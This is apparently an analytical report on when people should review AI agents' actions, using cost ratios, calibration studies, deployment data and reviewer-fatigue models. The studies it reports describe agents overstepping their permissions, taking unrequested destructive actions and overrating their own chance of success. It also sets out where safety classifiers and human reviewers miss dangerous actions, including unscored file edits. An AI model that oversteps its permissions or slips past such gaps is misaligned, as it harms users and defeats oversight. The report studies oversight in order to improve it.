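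Many safe classes would also fail the test. The chance of seeing no harm in 3k cases is only 22% if the true risk is half the threshold, and 74% if it is a tenth of the threshold. After one harm, the company would need more cases or would have to keep paying for reviews that aren't worthwhile.

These figures assume independent cases, but an agent often repeats nearly the same action. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. If cases fall into groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, each case counts for less than a third of an independent one, so the number needed rises from 30,000 to about 100,000. The cases must also resemble the agent's future work. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test suites were over three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries.

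Some researchers are trying to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. One method, importance sampling, tests an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million runs and an altered version does it once in a hundred. A thousand runs of the altered version produce about ten failures. The original is ten thousand times less likely to produce each one, so each counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is one in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this method to language models, with agents as its main motivation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts failures across a whole deployment from a much smaller set of test queries.

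Such methods could eventually make a threshold of 0.01% practical for some harms. But someone has to specify the harmful output in advance, and whether an agent's command does damage often depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a backup exists. The estimates also need checking. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one family of methods tends to overestimate rare events, and proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

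### Wrong scores act like a wrong ratio

Doubling every risk score has the same effect as doubling the ratio, so an organisation whose scores are ten times too low or too high can agree on a ratio of 1,000 and in effect use 100 or 10,000. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made a classifier overconfident, Chow's rule produced a loss equivalent to 1.478 reviews per day, more than reviewing every day would have produced. The learned model, which uses past errors to correct the classifier's confidence, reduced the loss to 0.566.

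A scorer can also become miscalibrated when it is used under new conditions. Yu and colleagues applied the Columbia River classifier to ten other monitoring stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. Chow's rule sent at most 36% of days at any station for review, because the classifier's confidence scores stayed high. This was far too few, even though the stated costs were the same as before.

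Agents tend to be overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a 77% success rate. They put their chance of failure at 23% when it was 78%, so a gate that relied on their estimates would act as if the ratio were lower than it is by a factor of 3.4. That factor might be quite different for harm, which is much rarer than task failure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and concluded that the methods' scores are useful for ranking but need correction before being used as probabilities.

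A model's probability estimates can be off by different factors at different levels of risk. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) examined a model that reads police reports of car crashes and estimates the probability that various factors were present. Its average estimate was 4.8% when the true rate was 2.7%, which is like setting the ratio 1.8 times too high. Its low scores were also too high, possibly by a much larger factor. If the paper's fitted slope (1.63) and intercept (−0.82) belong to one curve that also holds for small scores, a score of 1% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.025%. A gate with a nominal ratio of 100 would then act as if the ratio were about 4,000, and in the running example it would review 60% of actions instead of 33%.

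Guard models, which classify an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe, are natural candidates to score an agent's risks. Researchers usually measure a guard model's calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, found errors between 22 and 49 percentage points for six public guard models tested on records of agents' work. Their own model, trained to be calibrated, had an error of 8 points.

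Calibration training greatly reduced how often the guard model referred cases for review. The model referred cases it was unsure about to a person or a stronger model, and the training cut the share it referred from 58–66% to 22–27%, depending on the test. The reduction was at least 35 percentage points in every test. In the running example, a hundredfold change in the cost ratio changes the review rate by slightly less than that. The uncalibrated version was more accurate on the cases it decided itself, but it decided far fewer.

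An error of 8 percentage points is 800 times the size of a 0.01% threshold. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller error of 1.3 percentage points for a score that rates an agent's plan before it runs. But they fitted the correction on only 60 artificial plans, and even if all 60 were harmless, that would show only that the risk is below about 5%.

A low average error can also hide a large mistake about small risks. Suppose 95% of an agent's actions have a one-in-a-million risk of harm, but the scorer estimates it at one in 10,000. That estimate is 100 times too high, yet it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the expected calibration error. A company with a high cost ratio should therefore compare predicted and actual numbers of harms among low-risk actions alone, although this again requires tens of thousands of cases.

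Some scores, like those in Turan's gate, aren't probabilities. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a language model rates the risk of each of an agent's actions from 0 to 1, with scores up to 0.3 labeled "low" and scores above 0.85 labeled "critical". If these scores were probabilities, thresholds of 1% and 0.01% would both fall in the bottom thirtieth of the "low" band. In one test, the full method missed 4% of risky cases and flagged 37% of harmless ones, the lowest rates among the methods compared.

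A scorer can also make the review rate look insensitive to the ratio. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With such scores, a gate would send nearly the same actions to a person at a ratio of 100 as at 10,000. The two colleagues might conclude that their agent's risks fall into two clusters and that their disagreement doesn't matter, although the actual risks could have any distribution.

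## Where deployed agents' actions fall on the risk scale

If few of an agent's actions have a risk of harm between 0.01% and 1%, the two colleagues can ignore their disagreement about the cost of a harm. Companies that make agents published a good deal of data about them in 2026, and most of it suggests that risky actions are rare. But nobody appears to have published a histogram of harm probabilities for a deployed agent, so the share of actions between 0.01% and 1% has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

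### Ratings of a million tool calls

The largest set of ratings comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single step, such as running a command or looking up a record. Anthropic's model Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings within clusters of similar calls. The vast majority of calls were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

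Even the clusters that Anthropic lists as high-risk mostly average below 5. Retrieving patients' medical records averages 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averages 3.6. The highest average listed, 6.0, is for attempts to hide code that leaks access keys. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters are safety tests rather than real work.

A rating of 1 means that nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. The scale therefore mixes H and p, describing how bad a failure would be at least as much as how likely it is. Like the scores in Turan's gate, the ratings are not probabilities. Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions, not as absolute measurements, so no rating corresponds to a threshold of 1% or 0.01%.

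Averaging over clusters also hides differences between the actions in them. If 999 actions in a cluster have a rating of 1 and one has a rating of 10, the cluster's average is 1.009. Even with true probabilities, a cluster of 1,000 actions would have the same average if each had a 0.1% risk of harm or if one were certain to do harm and the rest were harmless. The colleagues would disagree about every action in the first case, but in the second both would review only the harmful one. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so unusual uses are missing.

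The 0.8% figure looks more useful because it is a share of actions, but it doesn't show how many actions are risky. If irreversible actions were all fairly risky and the rest almost harmless, as in the earlier example with two clusters, the colleagues would agree to review 0.8% of actions. But whether an action can be undone affects the cost of a harm, not its probability. Most emails to customers do no damage, though they can't be unsent, while a faulty update to a live website can lose a lot of money before anyone reverses it.

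Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them support medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein scores stakes from 0 to 100 by how much decisions matter in the occupation that a tool supports, so a tool for bank transfers can score high even if it almost never fails.

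A scorer may also be least reliable where the colleagues disagree. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the risk tier of an agent's next tool call from the internal activity of two open models. At least 80% of the calls in the test data were low-risk. Medium-risk calls were much rarer and harder to separate from the rest. For one model, the classifier correctly identified 818 low-risk calls but only 24 medium-risk ones. The paper does not give probabilities for the tiers, so it is unclear whether "medium" covers the range from 0.01% to 1%.

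### How often agents ask, and what people answer

Before automatic review became common, most coding agents asked their users for permission. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe a week of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. Users therefore turned down about 46 of every 10,000 tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched the requests off from the start.

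The figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are similar. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Among users, 62% had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

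The 97% of actions that were approved were not necessarily all safe. In a controlled study by Anthropic, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the requests they reviewed. Rejected actions are not necessarily dangerous either. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, presumably because they want the work done differently.

The requests also cover an unrepresentative set of actions, because sessions with the requests switched off produce no approvals or refusals, and the actions in them may be just as risky or riskier. An approval rate is far too coarse to show whether risk falls above or below the thresholds in dispute. The 1,534 actions that Kiro's users approved would cause about 0.15 harms on average if their average risk were 0.01%, and about 15 if it were 1%, but the approval rate would be 97.1% in either case.

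Anthropic has also looked for actual harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the worst outcomes from 0 to 10, where 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. Estimating how often this happens across all sessions requires the share that were flagged, which Anthropic did not publish. If one session in 100 was flagged, such harm occurred in about one session in 1,600, and if one in 10,000 was flagged, it occurred in about one in 159,000. A session can contain hundreds of actions, so the risk per action would be lower.

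These records do show how easily a product's design changes the amount of human review. When the user's rules do not cover an action, Kiro's new option sends it to a language model, which approves it, blocks it or passes it to the user. In a week of use inside Amazon, about 30% of actions went to the model, and the model passed about 2% of those to a person. People reviewed roughly 0.6% of actions, compared with 15.8% in the earlier sample. The two samples may cover different users and kinds of work, but the drop is about 26-fold, which is larger than the change in review that a hundredfold change in the cost ratio produces in any of the five example distributions. Giri and Raina mention no estimate of the cost of harm.

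### The closest thing to a histogram

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough breakdown of how actions were handled when OpenAI's staff used the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks its network access. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request in place of a person.

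| What happened | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after automatic approval | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say that the proportions depend on the setting, but it still allows a rough estimate of the risk of the 713 approved actions. The automatic reviewer refused 90.3% of the dangerous actions in a synthetic test. If it catches the same share of real ones, and all seven refusals were right, it would have approved about 0.75 dangerous actions, an average risk of about 1 in 950 per approved action. If only one refusal was right, the average risk is about 1 in 6,600.

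Both estimates fall between 0.01% and 1%, the range the colleagues dispute. If these actions all have about the same risk, the dispute would cover about 7% of Codex's actions. This result does not depend much on the synthetic test. If all seven refusals were right, the average risk stays in the disputed range as long as the automatic reviewer catches between about 50% and 99% of dangerous actions. The calculation leaves out the 9,280 sandboxed actions, which the reviewer never examined. The sandbox limits the harm they can do, but an agent can still ruin files it has permission to edit.

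Test sets cannot replace such data, because their makers fill them with dangerous actions. Of the 125 actions in Turan's test set, only 42 were safe, while 52 needed approval and 31 deserved blocking. Developers add dangerous cases because the worst actions are too rare in normal use, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. To test a reviewer for the coding tool Cursor, they labelled 6,122 actions from about 12 hours of their colleagues' work, and then had to generate artificial cases.

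The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had language models play different human raters, and agreement among these simulated raters was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who disagree about whether an action needs approval are unlikely to agree on whether its risk is 0.1% or 0.01%.

### Four review rates from one classifier

Error rates for a deployed classifier also give some evidence of how risky agents' actions are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports these rates for the classifier that decides whether an action may run in that mode. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, first answers yes or no. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again and reasons before answering. This clears most of the false alarms but also some dangerous actions, so the full pipeline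 flags only 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning it would cause the harm if it ran, and a person who never makes mistakes reviews the flagged actions. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are then dangerous and 99,900 are harmless. The full pipeline flags 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 of the harmless ones. The company can choose between four policies.

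| Policy | Reviews per 100,000 actions | Misses | Cheapest when the ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | Below about 6 |
| Review what the full pipeline flags | 483 | 17 | About 6 to 780 |
| Review what the fast filter flags | 8,585 | 6.6 | About 780 to 13,900 |
| Review everything | 100,000 | 0 | Above about 13,900 |

Each boundary is the number of extra reviews divided by the number of harms they prevent. Reviewing everything the fast filter flags, instead of only what the full pipeline flags, adds 8,102 reviews and prevents 10.4 misses, or one miss for every 779 extra reviews.

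In effect, the classifier gives every action one of three risk scores. The average risk is 17% for actions that both stages flag, 0.13% for those that the fast filter flags but the second look clears, and 0.007% for those that the filter passes. The review rate therefore changes in steps. Raising the ratio from 10 to 700 would not change the review rate, but raising it from 700 to 900 would require almost 18 times as many reviews.

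The two colleagues' ratios fall on either side of the step at 780. At a ratio of 100, people should review 0.5% of actions, and at 10,000 they should review 8.6%. The colleagues disagree about the 8.1% of actions that the second look clears, a share close to the 7% in the Codex snapshot. If reviews cost $1, using the ratio of 10,000 when a harm really costs $100 wastes $71 per 1,000 actions, while using the ratio of 100 when a harm really costs $10,000 wastes $959.

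### How many actions are dangerous

The example assumes that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a share Anthropic did not measure. The next table varies that share and keeps the classifier's error rates the same.

| Dangerous actions | Ratios at which the best policy changes | Review rate at k = 100 | Review rate at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5; 78; 1,370 | 9.3% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6; 780; 13,900 | 0.5% | 8.6% |
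| 1 in 10,000 | 49; 7,790; 138,600 | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 480; 77,900; 1,390,000 | 0% | 0.4% |

When dangerous actions are a tenth as common, the steps move to ratios roughly ten times as high. The colleagues disagree on 91% of actions if 1 in 100 is dangerous, but on only 0.4% if 1 in 100,000 is. Counting the dangerous actions could therefore narrow their dispute as much as agreeing on the cost of a harm would.

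Where actions fall on the risk scale also affects which mistake is worse. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the disputed actions have an average risk of 0.013%, below the dividing line of 0.02% worked out earlier for these two ratios. A company that uses the ratio of 10,000 to be safe then wastes $80 per 1,000 actions on too much review if the true ratio is 100, while using 100 when 10,000 is true wastes $23.

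The Codex snapshot suggests that about 1 action in 1,300 is dangerous. This estimate counts all seven refusals as correct and adds the 0.75 dangerous actions that the reviewer probably missed. The true share is lower if some refusals were wrong and higher if dangerous actions also happened inside the sandbox. It could easily be different for agents that do something other than write code for OpenAI.

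### How firm the steps are

The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. If the cases are independent, the 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%, and the fast filter's 6.6% with about 2% to 17%. With 1 dangerous action in 1,000, the last step, above which people should review everything, could therefore fall at any ratio from 5,500 to 38,000. The colleague with a ratio of 10,000 can't tell from these data whether to review 8.6% of actions or all of them. The step at 780 has even less evidence behind it, because the two miss rates differ by only about five of the 52 cases.

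Those 52 cases may also be easier to detect than most. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they include only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Combining the two sets assumes that both describe the same kind of work and that customers' agents behave like those of Anthropic's staff.

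The steps depend on the kind of danger. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, the fast filter missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, these miss rates put the steps at ratios of about 5, 2,080 and 50,800.

Auto mode also works differently from the example. When the classifier flags an action, auto mode blocks it and tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore typically leads to one more attempt by the agent instead of taking a minute of a person's time, which is a reason to block more actions than would be justified if a person had to review each one. Claude Code also lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the project, without a classifier check. If only 30% of actions reached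 the classifier, as with the model in Kiro, reviewing everything that the fast filter flags would mean reviewing about 2.6% of all actions.

### When the dangerous actions are ambiguous

The classifier does much worse when a user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a test built from 128 everyday requests from system administrators, such as cleaning up old code branches or cancelling stale jobs. Each request came with a fixed list of the items the agent had permission to touch. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could refer to and whether they concerned live systems.

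The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them targeted items it wasn't permitted to change. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 20%. Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier because the agent edited a project file directly instead of running a command. Of the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

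On these tasks, the classifier flagged 29.7% of unsafe actions and 31.9% of safe ones, which is no better than flagging actions at random. If all of an agent's work were like this and 1 action in 1,000 was dangerous, only one step would remain, at a ratio of about 1,000, as in the earlier case where every action has the same risk.

A mixture is more realistic, because most harmless actions are routine and the classifier might still flag only 0.4% of them, while the dangerous ones tend to come from vague requests. The last table combines Anthropic's false-alarm rate with different miss rates for the full pipeline. It leaves out the policy of reviewing everything the fast filter flags, because Ji and colleagues did not measure the filter separately.

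| Miss rate of the full pipeline | Reviewing its flags pays above | Reviewing everything pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (Anthropic's 52 cases) | 6 | 5,850 |
| 70.3% (AmPermBench, actions the classifier examined) | 14 | 1,420 |
| 81.0% (AmPermBench, all actions) | 22 | 1,230 |

The higher miss rates move the two steps closer together. A flag is worth less because fewer of the flagged actions are dangerous, and an unflagged action is riskier because the classifier misses more of the dangerous ones. Little changes for the colleague with a ratio of 100, and people should still review about 0.4% of actions. The colleague with a ratio of 10,000 should no longer rely on the classifier at all.

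Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. They tested one model on four kinds of task in April 2026, and a language model judged whether each action was safe. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44 of them.

Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, has since attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and that later improvements cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. The classifier now also checks for unsaved work before it allows a command that could discard it. Neither change shows how well the classifier would do on AmPermBench today.

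A better classifier would not catch the file edits, which account for 51 of the 142 unsafe actions, because auto mode lets them run without scoring them. Anthropic exempts them because users can review and reverse changes to a project's code, but in the test the edited files controlled running jobs and stored data. A gate built this way assigns the edits zero risk, so they will reach a person only if the company reviews everything, however high it sets the cost ratio.

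## What changes when reviewers miss things or tire

Most of the review rates so far are for reviewers who catch every harmful action they see. But the review threshold, 1/(ek), depends on the catch rate e as much as on the cost ratio k. A company that doesn't know whether its reviewers catch 10% or 100% is as unsure of its threshold as one that doesn't know whether a harm costs $1,000 or $10,000.

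A low catch rate is worse than a low ratio in one respect. If m is the agent's average risk, the cost per action in units of one review is

R(t) + ekM(t) + (1 − e)km.

The first two terms are the earlier formula with ek in place of k. The third is the harm that reviewers would miss even if they saw every action, and no choice of threshold reduces it.

A company that averages uncertain costs can also average the catch rate and multiply it by the average ratio. This works only if the catch rate and the ratio are independent. If reviewers catch costly harms more often than minor ones, the company should average the product of the two instead.

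### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic measured how often people asked to approve a coding agent's commands catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it concerned. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

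The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. That catch rate effectively divides the cost ratio by 7.4, so no action is worth reviewing unless a harm costs more than 7.4 times as much as a review. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which raised the divisor from about 6 to 20.

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The table applies these catch rates to the running example.

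| Catch rate | Review rate at k = 100 | Review rate at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (assumed so far) | 33% | 67% |
| 59.6% (Yan, every action approved by hand) | 30% | 63% |
| 17% (Anthropic, early in a session) | 21% | 54% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 19% | 52% |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts) | 12% | 45% |

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what people had to catch. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. They blocked 12% of phone calls to the airport but 79% of public posts that revealed the user was travelling. Few of these actions would have done serious harm, so the 59.6% doesn't measure how often reviewers would catch a disastrous one. The participants also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required, a kind of mistake the formula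 leaves out.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic's result comes from so many testers that the true rate for similar people in similar sessions is probably between 12% and 16%. People at work may behave differently. The testers could have been less careful because they had no projects of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Real dangers are also often less obvious than the planted commands. Some of the decline during a session may reflect who reaches the fiftieth prompt, since people who approve without reading get there sooner.

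Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it made auto mode the default for many customers, and reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Different commands could change both figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a far higher miss rate for auto mode on ambiguous requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that harm still occurred in 62.7% of dangerous tasks under auto mode on one of its tests, although that paper also promotes its own rival system.

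Outside commentators have questioned the figure for human reviewers less. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the day after publication that "confirmation fatigue is real", and pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for independent confirmation of a different claim about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

Among the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval, a difference in the same direction as in the experiment. But Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

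In the study, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, or about 5%. The testers were weakest on the cases the classifier missed, which matters a good deal for a gate that combines a classifier with people. In the earlier example with 1 dangerous action in 1,000 and a classifier that misses 17%, reviewing everything instead of only the flagged actions is worthwhile above a ratio of 5,850 if reviewers are perfect. If they catch only 5% of the dangerous actions the classifier doesn't flag, that threshold rises to about 113,000. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, but even a catch rate of 11% would put the threshold above 50,000.

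Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with the rule. At a ratio of 10,000, even a reviewer with a 5% catch rate is worth using for any action with a risk above 0.2%.

### Why fatigue breaks the simple rule

Earlier research gives reasons to expect catch rates to fall with use. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. A developer who approves commands while writing code faces both problems.

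If reviewing lowers the catch rate, e is no longer a fixed number. A higher ratio lowers the threshold, so people review more actions. This tires them and lowers e, which raises the threshold again. A company could repeat the calculation until the threshold stops changing, but the result would still be wrong because the formula includes what an extra review catches but not how it reduces the reviewer's attention to all the others.

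The correction is short. Let S be the expected number of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, per action the agent takes, and let d be the rate at which the average catch rate falls as the review rate rises. One more review at the threshold catches et harms on average but loses dS harms among the other reviewed actions. It is worthwhile as long as k(et − dS) exceeds 1, so the best threshold satisfies

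t = 1/(ek) + dS/e.

The first term is the old rule. The second doesn't contain k, so the threshold can't fall below it, however severe the harm is.

Suppose the agent in the running example takes 100 actions per session, and the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the fiftieth, then stays at 5%. The two endpoints come from Anthropic's study, and the rest is an assumption.

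| | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate, perfect reviewers | 33% | 67% |
| Review rate, old rule with tiring reviewers | 19% | 51% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Review rate, corrected rule | 16% | 21% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 13.4% | 13.7% |

Under the old rule, the cautious colleague would review 51% of actions but stop fewer harmful ones than if they reviewed 21%. Under the corrected rule, the two colleagues' review rates differ by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 33 when reviewers are perfect. Even if a harm were infinitely costly, actions with a risk below about 5.7% should run without review, because reviewing them would distract people from riskier ones. The lognormal agent is much safer, so this threshold is lower for its actions, at about 0.1%. Even so, people should never review more than about 16% of them.

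These figures depend on one person reviewing a whole session. If a fresh reviewer takes over every ten prompts, the catch rate barely falls and the second term almost disappears. A company with a team of reviewers can arrange this, but a developer who supervises an agent alone can't.

### Simulated reviewers

Turan studied the same feedback by simulation, using the 125 deliberately difficult actions described earlier. Turan set the costs at 50 for running an action that should be blocked, 5 for running one that needs approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to a person. With these costs and perfect reviewers, the gate escalated almost everything because the scorer could avoid all misses only by also flagging nearly every safe action. A stronger scoring model could let a few actions run, but the improvement was small.

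Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate with fewest misses | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
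| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The misses include dangerous actions that the gate ran and those that the tired reviewer approved. Turan leaves the cost of reviewing out of this calculation, so the best escalation rate matches the limit above, where a harm costs far more than a review.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring how people tire, and describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption. A reviewer who starts out perfect is also very different from one who catches 17%, so Turan treats the miss rates as lower bounds. The best escalation rate may also be different for real agents. About two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or deserved blocking, which is close to the best escalation rates of 64% to 72%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the best rate is presumably much lower.

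Turan measured agreement among three simulated raters, which were language-model personas. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. This test doesn't establish whether human reviewers differ as much, but if they do, the catch rate a company measures depends partly on whose judgment of danger it uses.

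Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They simulated experts who classify images in sessions of 100 or 200 images. The experts' accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then declined, in one dataset from a peak of 80–100% to 40–50%. Only cases sent to the expert added to the workload. On all four image datasets, a program trained to take workload into account was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant. It could save the expert for hard cases and stop deferring once the expert was likely to do worse than the AI.

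Zhang and colleagues also based the shape of their curves on earlier psychology research, not on data from people doing this task. The warm-up phase suggests that a reviewer who sees very few actions may perform below their best. Neither Turan's model nor the straight line above accounts for this. Other models leave out fatigue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes perfect reviewers and mentions fatigue as a future extension that would make too much escalation harmful as well as slow.

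### With a fixed reliability target, weak reviewers mean more review

Under the cost-based rule, worse reviewers should see fewer actions. But a company that has promised a certain level of reliability is under pressure to have more actions reviewed, to make up for what each review misses.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *READY or Not* how strong this effect can be. They asked 16 AI systems 750 audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and the researchers simulated a clinician's review of answers below a confidence threshold. They assumed that reviewed cases would end with the right answer a fixed share of the time, and they varied that share.

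For each system and each of 31 reliability targets, the researchers used half of the cases to choose the threshold that required the least review, then tested it on the other half. A policy qualified if the results from the second half supported the target with 95% confidence, given the assumed quality of review. This produced 496 policies for each assumption about review quality.

| Assumed success of a reviewed case | Average share of cases reviewed | Policies that qualified |
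|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 318 |
| 85% | 65.1% | 472 |
| 90% | 53.0% | 469 |
| 95% | 44.6% | 467 |
| 100% | 38.9% | 463 |

Raising reviewers' assumed success rate from 80% to 100% cut the review burden by 37 percentage points. This is slightly larger than the effect of a hundredfold change in the cost ratio on the review rate in the running example. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person. Slightly fewer policies qualified when the assumed rate rose above 85%, because the more optimistic assumptions led to thresholds with less review, and a few of those failed on the second half of the cases.

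The success rate differs from the catch rate because it includes cases the AI had already answered correctly. If the AI is right on 60% of the cases it refers and reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, a success rate of 80% means they correct half of its errors, and 90% means they correct three-quarters. All the assumptions in the table are therefore much more favourable than 13.6%. They also hold the success rate constant, although a stricter threshold sends reviewers harder cases and a heavier load tires them.

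Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which a policy still qualifies. For a reliability target of 76%, this was 69% for Claude Opus 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A company can compare this rate with its own reviewers' measured success rate. GLM-5.2 referred only 10.9% of its cases and did not qualify even with perfect reviewers, because they saw too few of its mistakes.

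### Fewer reviews or better ones

One response to weak review is to review fewer actions more carefully. This can stop more harm when a few actions carry most of the risk. Suppose a company reviews the riskiest 5% of the lognormal agent's actions. The riskiest 1% of actions account for about 65% of the expected harm in that group. If reviewers spent five times as long on each of those and skipped the rest, they would stop more harm as long as their catch rate rose by more than 54%, for example from 13.6% to 21%. The gap between 17% and 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that improvements of this size are possible.

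Yan's experiment is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will bring the intended benefits. One group approved all 18 actions, and a second saw only the 10 that a model had referred to them. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
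|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Approve what a model refers | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Write rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

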